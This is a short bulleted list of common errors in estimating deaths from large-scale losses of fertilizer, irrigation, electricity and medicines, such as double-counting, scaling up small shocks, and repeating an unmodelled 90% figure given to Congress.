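- Adding up separate losses. Crediting nitrogen with half the harvest and irrigation with another 40% counts much of the same grain twice.
- Scaling up a small shock. A mild fertilizer shortage reveals little about a total cut-off.
- Assuming that help will arrive. Death rates from past blackouts and shortages are too low for a worldwide loss.
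- Leaving out the period. The estimated toll from losing medicines and electricity is eight times higher over ten years than over one.
- Counting repetitions as evidence. Several witnesses gave the 90% figure to Congress, but nobody has published a model that produces it.
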